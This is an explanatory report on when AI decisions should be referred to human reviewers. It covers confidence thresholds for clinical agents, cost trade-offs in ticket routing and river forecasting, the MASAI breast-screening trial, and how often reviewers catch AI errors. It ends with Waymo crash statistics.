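Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the evidence, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also had to state its confidence as a percentage. Without review, the agents answered between 66% and 76% of the questions correctly.

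The testing method, called READY, has two stages. On half of the cases, the researchers looked for the confidence threshold that referred the fewest cases while keeping the combined accuracy of agent and reviewers at 81% or more. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other half. An agent passed if they could conclude with 95% confidence that combined accuracy on that half was at least 76%. The researchers included the five-point margin because a threshold that barely meets a target on one sample will often miss it on the next. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies passed the second stage with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

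Fifteen of the 16 agents passed, but one, Gemini-3.1-Pro, did so only by referring every case. The other 14 referred between 21% and 68% of cases. No reviewers took part, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right. Some of the passes depend heavily on that figure. For example, GPT-5.6-Luna would have failed with reviewers who were right 88% of the time.

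Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Sonnet 5 scored 0.68 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across the 16 agents, AUROC had almost no relation to accuracy, so a deployer can't infer AUROC from a benchmark score.

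The highest AUROC was only 0.71. Each agent's error rate was 12% to 41% lower on the half of cases where it was most confident than on all cases. In the claims example, the system keeps 70% of claims, and its error rate is two-thirds lower on those. An insurer that relied on an agent's stated confidence should therefore expect to refer more claims, or accept more errors, than the example assumes.

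Some agents also gave too few different confidence values, and Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five. When hundreds of cases share one value, the deployer has to refer all of them or none, so the share of cases referred at any single target is a noisy measure for comparing agents. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right. But Qwen referred 62% of cases and MiniMax 34%, because Qwen had no usable threshold close to the target.

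A 76% target is low for medical work. At a target of 85%, every agent had to refer more than 90% of cases, partly because the test's five-point margin raises the target to 90%, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve alone. When Chatrath and colleagues required a sound procedure as well as the right answer, the average share of cases referred, over all targets, rose from 53% to 70%. A deployer that tests only final answers could therefore hire too few reviewers.

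### How the cost of an error changes the result

Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested referral on a public set of 47,837 IT support tickets in eight categories. A simple classifier based on word frequencies misrouted 15.3% of the test tickets when it routed all of them. Gupta assumed that having a person route a ticket costs 1 unit and a wrong route costs 5. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the classifier routed 70.5% of the tickets, got 5% of those wrong, and referred the rest to people. The average cost fell 38%, from 0.763 to 0.472 units a ticket.

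This classifier's error rate was two-thirds lower on the tickets it kept, the same reduction assumed in the claims example. That assumption is therefore realistic for a system trained on tens of thousands of labelled cases.

Gupta then tried 16 combinations of costs. The table shows the results when a referral costs 1 unit. These results come from a finer set of possible thresholds, so the figures for an error cost of 5 differ slightly from those above.

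| Cost of a wrong route | Route every ticket | Refer every ticket | Refer below a threshold | Saving over the cheaper extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 20 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 32% |

When errors are cheap, routing every ticket automatically is almost as good as using a threshold. When they are very expensive, the classifier has to refer most tickets, so it saves less labour. A threshold beat both routing everything automatically and referring everything in 14 of the 16 combinations. In the other two, a wrong route cost at most a third more than a referral. These results assume that people route every referred ticket correctly and exclude the cost of the system itself.

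### Confidence that is too low or too high

At the costs in Gupta's main test, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 80%. That threshold would have cost 0.556 units a ticket, 18% more than the 60% threshold Gupta chose by measuring costs on labelled tickets. The classifier was underconfident, as about 85% of the predictions it made with 60% to 70% confidence were right.

Gupta found severe overconfidence in four small language models, each tested with two kinds of prompt on 1,000 tickets. The highest accuracy was 47.7%. When its prompt included examples, GPT-4o-mini gave 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on only 45.9% of them. An organization that trusted those confidence scores would have let the model route every ticket.

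Recalibration replaces a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on earlier cases where it stated the same confidence. GPT-4o-mini stated 100% confidence on every ticket, and recalibration changed this to 48%. The new figure was roughly right on average, but because it was the same for every ticket, it couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt referred all 1,000 tickets to people, and the eighth routed only 19 automatically. Agreement among the eight combinations predicted errors better than the stated confidence of most of the models, but a deployer would have to run all eight on every ticket to use it.

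This result clearly shows that those models should not be deployed under those costs. It is weak evidence about language models in general, because the models were small and were given only the category names and at most three examples of each, while the classifiers were trained on more than 33,000 labelled tickets.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* shows that an overconfident system can cost more than having an expert review every case. The paper's system uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, which can harm salmon. In the study's illustrative costs, an expert's review of one day costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. Using Chow's rule to decide which days to refer cost 0.416 units a day with the system's ordinary probabilities and 1.478 when the system was deliberately made overconfident, compared with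 1 for having the expert review every day.

A separate model trained to predict the system's errors reduced the cost for the overconfident system to 0.566. For the ordinary system, it raised the cost to 0.567, even though it ranked errors slightly better than the system's own confidence did. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a review, a day predicted to be cool needs review if the chance of error is above 1%. The error model's training data contained only about 100 errors, too few to estimate such small risks well, and it referred 44% of days, while Chow's rule referred 31%.

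The river study also compared referral with having the system predict a warm day at much lower probabilities, a comparison that many tests of referral omit. This alternative would avoid most of the expensive misses without any review, at a cost of 0.596 units a day. Assuming an expert who makes no mistakes, Chow's rule cost 30% less than this and the error model only 5% less. The system was already right on 93% of the days that the error model referred, so an expert who was right on 90% of them would have lowered overall accuracy.

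### When the data change

The same study applied the system, without retraining, to ten other river stations. Its error rate rose from 7% to between 34% and 83%. Its confidence didn't fall enough to match, so Chow's rule referred only 8% to 36% of days to people. The rule was not the cheapest policy at any station.

The researchers also added a check on how far each day's weather and river flow were from the training data. It flagged every day at all ten stations, so the system defaulted to sending every day to the expert. This policy had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, assuming a perfect expert with unlimited time. But the check could not identify the riskier days. When reviewers had to cover exactly half of the days and were right 95% of the time, the average cost was 1.77 units a day, compared with 1.87 with no review. A deployer that sees this pattern should stop automatic decisions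 until it has tested the system on local data.

Smaller changes can also make a threshold wrong. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS screening services. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibrating. Without this trial run, the services would have started live use with the wrong threshold.

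### A randomized trial in breast screening

The strongest evidence from a working clinic comes from MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system used a risk score to assign each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

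MASAI tested a limited form of partial deferral. The system determined whether a mammogram needed a second reader, but at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

The trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) brings together its three published analyses. Reading workload fell by 44%. Removing all second readings would have cut it by about half, so radiologists still did only a small share of them.

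| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, so their rate would show whether a single reader was missing too many cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported this rate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). It was 12% lower with AI, with an uncertainty range of 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore supports the conclusion that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but leaves open whether it was better.

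AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but the interval-cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. The trial also can't separate the effect of using AI to assign mammograms to one or two readers from the effect of using it to mark suspicious areas.

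MASAI tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software, so a clinic that updates the software is no longer using the system from the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half of the women with those cancers would have had a single reader. The update seems to be an improvement, but it changes which women get a second reader, and a later update could perform worse.

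### When no threshold is good enough

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sets out a rule for deciding whether a system may settle any cases without review. Before the test, the deployer sets η, the highest acceptable error rate, and B, the largest share of cases that its reviewers can handle. A confidence threshold is acceptable only if

upper bound on the error rate ≤ η, and share of cases referred ≤ B.

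The upper bound, usually at 95% confidence, allows for the chance that the test sample was unusually easy. If no threshold meets both conditions, the system does not qualify and a person should check every case.

Chatrath and colleagues' results show that the decision to automate can depend heavily on the review budget. The researchers set a target for combined accuracy instead of a limit on errors, but the reasoning is the same. At the 76% target, a hospital that could review 40% of cases would have nine qualifying agents, and one that could review 30% would have three. A hospital that could review only 20% would have none, so it should leave the audits to people or find more reviewers.

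An agent can also fail because there is too little evidence that it meets the target. GLM-5.2 referred only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated combined accuracy of 76.2%, just above the 76% target, but it failed because the lower bound was 72.5%. It would have failed even with perfect reviewers, because they would have seen so few of its cases. If the estimate stayed at 76.2%, confirming that the true figure was above 76% would take roughly 100,000 cases. GLM-5.2 would have passed with a stricter threshold that referred 32% of cases, but a deployer that chose this threshold after seeing the test results would need new cases to confirm it.

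The smallest useful sample is easy to calculate for a system that makes no errors in the test. If its true error rate is η, the chance of n independent cases in a row without an error is (1 − η)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than η, this chance must be 5% or less, so

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − η).

For a limit of 1%, the deployer needs 299 error-free cases. For 0.1% it needs 2,995.

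Most systems make some errors, so they need a larger audit sample. In the claims example, partial deferral stops being the cheapest option when the system's error rate on the claims it keeps reaches nearly 2.9%. If the true rate is 2%, the system has slightly less than an even chance of passing an audit of 1,000 of these claims. Auditing about 2,100 claims raises that chance to around 80% and costs about $31,500, at $15 a claim. If the system narrowly fails a small audit, the insurer should keep having people handle every claim for now, but with $120,000 a year at stake, a larger audit could be worth paying for.

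These sample sizes assume independent cases. A hundred invoices from one supplier share a layout, and a system that misreads one may misread them all, so they provide much less evidence than invoices from a hundred suppliers. A pass applies only to the system and the mix of cases tested. Chatrath and colleagues would repeat the test after any material change to the model, its tools or the cases it receives, though a change in the price of review requires only a new calculation.

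## Experiments on human review of AI output

Tests of partial deferral usually assume that reviewers are right at least 90% of the time. Researchers can check this assumption by planting known errors in AI output and counting how many the reviewers catch. In several experiments, reviewers caught fewer than half. The result also depends on whether an examiner decides a referred claim from scratch or checks the system's answer. Checking should be quicker, but the examiner then sees the system's answer before forming their own.

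### Errors in AI-drafted messages to patients

Many US doctors now answer patients' online messages by editing an AI-written draft. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch the errors in such drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies that the physicians could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a medication name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

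PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. For each error, therefore, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would be misled. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

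The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how many errors they would have made writing the replies themselves. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant, but didn't vary the share of faulty drafts to test this.

A catch rate this low would make partial deferral a mistake for the claims insurer. Its system would get about 15% of the referred claims wrong. If examiners missed two-thirds of those errors, the residual error rate on the referred claims would be about 10%, instead of the 5% in the example. Partial deferral would then cost $1.99 million a year, compared with $1.8 million for people alone. Examiners would have to catch about 54% of the system's errors for the two to cost the same. Faster checking could also make up the difference, but only if it cut the cost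 of checking a claim from $15 to less than about $8.50.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it in 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

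Experience helped, but even the experts got most of these cases wrong. The drop probably overstates the harm compared with working without AI, because correct suggestions may have improved the other ratings. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real system performs.

Reviewers did somewhat better in an experiment where they judged each case before seeing the AI's answer. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with a warning that the AI could be wrong, and said how far they agreed. The researchers had planted 26 false scores that the reviewers could have checked against the videos. Reviewers disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time and with accurate AI scores 10% of the time.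 They caught 55% of the planted scores that were four points off on a five-point scale, but only 29% of those that were two points off.

Missing a planted error did less harm here than in the physicians' experiment, because each reviewer had already recorded a score and usually kept it. Reviewers changed their scores in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, and only 17% of those changes moved towards the error. For the insurer, this suggests hiding the system's answer until an examiner has decided the referred claim, which would cost nothing extra because the $15 in the example already pays for a decision from scratch. An organization that planned to save labour by having people skim AI answers would lose that saving by doing the same.

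### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people with AI, people alone and AI alone. They measured differences in performance as Hedges' g, in which 0.5 means half a standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination did better than people alone when people outperformed AI (g = 0.46), but worse than AI alone when AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

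Most of those experiments used older systems that classify or predict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and that the shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only those from 2022 and 2023, so it was reasonable to expect newer AI to change the result.

The earlier study's main findings have so far held for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier study. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements included AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. Some of the shortfall may also come from the method of comparison, because whichever side did better in a small experiment may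 have been lucky.

The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when they worked on the same part. This result favours dividing cases between people and AI over having people review every answer. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory because the experiments that divided the work also differed in other ways.

Poor experimental conditions might explain some of the disappointing results. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When the AI explained its answers, people working with it did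 worse than the better of the human or the AI alone if they got no feedback (g = −0.31), and may have done better if they did get feedback (g = 0.30, with an uncertainty range that includes zero). None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so these results don't prove that feedback works, but they give deployers a reason to test it on their own reviewers.

### How review reduces the time AI saves

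OpenAI's GDPval benchmark shows how much of AI's apparent speed advantage disappears when an expert has to check the work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, and each task produces a report, spreadsheet, slide deck or similar work product. When OpenAI announced the benchmark in 2025, it said AI models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure includes only the model's running time.

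In the accompanying paper, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, add the expert's time. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster than the expert. But graders preferred its work to the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is

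4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the average is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times faster.

| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed-up, model time only | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
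| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of these models, but using it would have taken the expert longer than doing the work unaided.

The calculation may understate how much AI helps, because an expert could often repair a weak report instead of starting again, and might accept one slightly worse than their own. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's study of how to measure the time AI saves, therefore gives a range for a single attempt. GPT-5 makes the expert 1.12 times faster if repairing a poor attempt takes as long as the whole task, and 3.56 times faster if repairs take no time. Review time sets this upper limit, since even a model that answered instantly could not make the expert more than 3.7 times faster unless review took less time.

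The calculation also assumes that review catches every failure, and it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the GPT-5 attempts that had lost to a human's work, they judged about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, which is at most about 18% of all its attempts. At 18%, a perfect 109-minute review of every attempt, with a full redo of each such failure, would be worthwhile only if each failure would otherwise cost more than about 17 hours of an expert's pay. Many mistakes in a client's accounts would cost that much, but few in an internal slide deck would.

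No comparable figure seems to exist for current models. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) tested that model on an adapted version of GDPval and ranked it somewhat below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but this version compares models with each other, not with experts. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. If experts preferred a model's work 90% of the time, the model would make them about 2.6 times faster, assuming it ran at GPT-5's speed and review still took 109 minutes.

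AI drafts can save very little time on short tasks. They cut the time doctors took to reply to patients by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, so staff had more text to read for no benefit. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations, reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves.

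### How much checking is worth paying for

A reviewer can always save time by checking less, so a measurement of time saved means little without a count of the errors that get through. Lijo combines the two in the break-even defect cost, where a defect is anything in the finished work that its owner would send back:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task / extra defects per task.

If AI saves 18 minutes a task but lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it saves 600 minutes (18/0.03) for each extra defect. It is therefore worth using only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to fix. If AI drafts save a doctor 20 seconds a message but add one undetected error per thousand messages, the break-even is about 330 minutes per error, and the harm from a missed blood clot would far outweigh that saving.

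Lijo also applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who chose a consulting task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if a wrong answer for a client could be fixed in less than the break-even time of about 47 minutes.

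To work out how long a reviewer should check, Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, R the time to repair an error found in review, and c the cost in minutes of an error that gets through. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about q/κ, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if

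q > κ / (c − R).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, people should stop checking them.

Above the threshold, the best policy is to check each draft until the chance of an undetected error falls to 0.85%. This takes 11.5 minutes a draft if 8.5% of drafts are wrong, and 3.5 minutes if a better model gets only 1.7% wrong. Over this range, a better model reduces checking time but leaves the chance of an undetected error at 0.85%.

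A reviewer who believes that a model is ten times as accurate as it is can save about 12 minutes a draft by checking less, but loses 33.5 minutes a draft once the extra errors are included. These figures depend on the search formula, which assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. Lijo shows that overconfidence in the model never increases review time or reduces the number of missed errors, whatever the relationship between review time and error detection.

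Under the rule for error-free samples used in audits, auditors must check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the model's error rate is below 0.85%. If they find one error, they need about 560 drafts. Both figures are valid only if the auditors catch every error. If they caught only a third, as the physicians did, 352 apparently clean drafts would show only that the error rate was below about 2.5%.

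Lijo tested some of these predictions on AI reviewers, not people. One Claude model checked short financial briefs against company filings, with instructions that gave the cost of each check and of each missed error. When the instructions said 3% of briefs were wrong but 30% actually were, the reviewer made about seven fewer checks, out of a possible nine, than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief, so all the missed errors came from checking too little.

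Some of the physicians who missed the danger in the drafts may have skimmed them, as Huang and colleagues' delegation model would predict for reviewers who bear little of the cost of an error. Others may have read carefully without recognizing it. More time would help only those who skimmed, and Biro and colleagues' results don't show how many did.

### Does review give false assurance?

Weak review can do more harm than the errors it misses, because an organization that trusts it may drop other safeguards. Suppose the claims insurer believes its examiners catch 90% of the system's errors, but they catch only a third. It would expect errors to remain in 1.5% of referred claims, when the true figure is about 10%.

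Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the legal system has substituted a procedure for evidence about legal AI. New York's rules and guidance tell lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully, but no adequate evidence exists on how often legal AI fails, how badly, or how likely a lawyer is to notice. Companies' legal duties to oversee the AI they deploy could fail in the same way if a company can meet them by assigning a reviewer without measuring what that reviewer catches.

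Omissions can be harder to catch than false statements. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether it exists, but nothing in a filing points to a relevant precedent that the AI left out. Reviewers who have the source material can catch some omissions without redoing the work, so Williams is too pessimistic in concluding that only redoing it can reveal what is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians, who could compare each draft with the patient's message, caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they missed most of both.

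Reviewers also miss many errors in human work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials, scientists reviewing manuscripts found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted, and training helped little. An organization that declines to automate because its reviewers are unreliable may be relying on equally unreliable review of its own staff's work.

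Several remedies could make review more effective.

The most promising approach is to make the output easier to check, for example by linking each figure to the page it came from. In Lijo's example, cutting the average time to find an error from 5 minutes to 1 would lower the share of errors that get through from 0.85% to 0.17%. If 5% of drafts were wrong, the best checking time would also fall, from about 9 minutes to 3.4. For omissions, a reviewer can list the facts that should appear and look for each one. Fox and colleagues tested this with AI reviewers of medical notes. Without a list, the reviewers could barely tell a note with a missing fact from a complete one. With a list, the better of two methods raised false alarms on 6% of complete notes and detected 37% of the notes with omissions, which is an improvement but still misses most of them.

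An organization can also plant errors in its own reviewers' work, provided it removes them before anyone acts on them. For the insurer, planting 100 errors would cost about $1,500 in examiner time and measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a catch rate of one third from the 54% it needs. Telling reviewers which errors they missed would give them the kind of feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend testing. The planted errors must resemble real ones. If they are as obvious as the largest errors in Dong and colleagues' experiment, the organization will overestimate its reviewers' catch rate.

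If two examiners each miss two-thirds of the errors independently, together they miss 44%, which is just low enough for the insurer. They may miss the same errors, however, which would raise that share. A second reading of every referred claim would also cost $450,000 a year, nearly four times what partial deferral saves. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, by contrast, AI support replaced many second readings.

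AI second readers are much cheaper than human ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which people would have to spend time checking. Adding models helps less when they vote on a verdict, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Pooling every error that any model reports makes better use of small differences between models, but it also pools their false alarms.

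Giving reviewers more time should help if they are rushing. Under Lijo's formula, with κ at 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 33% of errors in 2 minutes and 95% in 15. The insurer could spend $4 more on each referred claim before partial deferral lost its advantage, enough for about a quarter more review time. But extra time can't make up for a lack of knowledge. One of the videos in the experiment by Dong and colleagues gave the wrong stage of the cell cycle for DNA replication. All 12 reviewers initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it, whereas the AI flagged the mistake.

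### What to do when review fails

If the remedies don't work or cost too much, the deployer has to compare full automation with people alone. If the insurer's examiners catch a third of the errors, each check costs $15 and avoids about $10 of errors, so the insurer should stop paying for those checks. Full automation then costs $19.50 a claim and people alone cost $18, so it is cheaper not to deploy the system. If the system got 5% of all claims wrong instead of 6%, full automation would cost $17.50 a claim and would be the cheaper option.

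Reviewers can also make an accurate system worse by overturning its correct answers. If they catch a share s of its errors and wrongly overturn a share f of its correct answers, review reduces errors only when

s × q > f × (1 − q).

In Dong and colleagues' experiment, reviewers caught 44% of errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct answers. If reviewers with those rates reversed every yes-or-no answer they doubted, review would reduce errors only if the system was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time. With a system that was wrong on 2% of cases, review would raise the error rate to about 11%. Real reviewers would probably look again before reversing an answer, and those rates come from a different kind of task. But the general problem gets worse as AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reverse.

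In Lijo's experiment, a small AI model drafted 140 briefs without a natural error. In one comparison, an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 such drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as a stronger model working alone, and took 3.2 times as long. The 140 clean briefs put the error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking was worth its cost only above 4.5%, so the evidence favoured full automation.

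A clean audit doesn't justify ending review if a rare fault could cause a very large loss, but review protects against such a fault only if the reviewers would notice it. If examiners in the claims example simply accepted the system's answers, they would no longer halve the chance of the $20 million loss. Partial deferral would then cost $200,000 more a year, which by itself would make it cheaper to use people alone. If review fails where the law requires effective human oversight, the deployer can't automate fully and has to improve the review or leave the task to people.

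## Systems kept, cut back and withdrawn

Records of deployed systems can show the cost of returning work to people after a system has taken it over, which tests leave out. But these records are messier than tests, because companies publish the figures that suit them and several things usually change at once. It can therefore be hard to tell which cost led a deployer to keep or drop a system.

### Waymo on city streets

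Waymo carries passengers in cars that have no driver. This is full automation, since nobody checks the car's decisions before it acts on them. When Waymo opened the service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, it knew roughly what human drivers earn and how often they crash, but it couldn't know how often its own cars would injure people, because measuring such a low rate takes millions of miles of driving.

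By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo's cars therefore had about three serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58.

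Waymo does this calculation itself, but it uses crash reports required by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, and identifies each report so that others can repeat the work. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, an adjustment that favours its cars. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

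The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did a separate check in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

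Insurance claims show a similar gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids. In RAND's simulation, driverless cars went on sale when they were 10% safer than human drivers, and Waymo is well past that point on city streets.

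There is less evidence on the worst outcomes. At the recent US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance Waymo has driven would produce about three deaths, too few for a useful comparison. Some insurers also want more data on ordinary crashes. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' association NAMIC wants credible figures on how often automated cars cause losses, how large those losses are and what repairs cost before its members price automated miles differently.

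Waymo's survival doesn't prove that its cars are cheaper than drivers. They completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, a state record, but *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that they now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger. The cars avoid about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If each of those cost $100,000, avoiding them would be worth 31 cents a mile. A driver who earned $25 an hour and averaged 15 miles an hour would cost $1.67 a mile. On these rough assumptions, labour is by far the larger saving. The low error cost matters because regulators would be unlikely to let a company replace drivers with cars that injured more people.

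### A fault that the average hides

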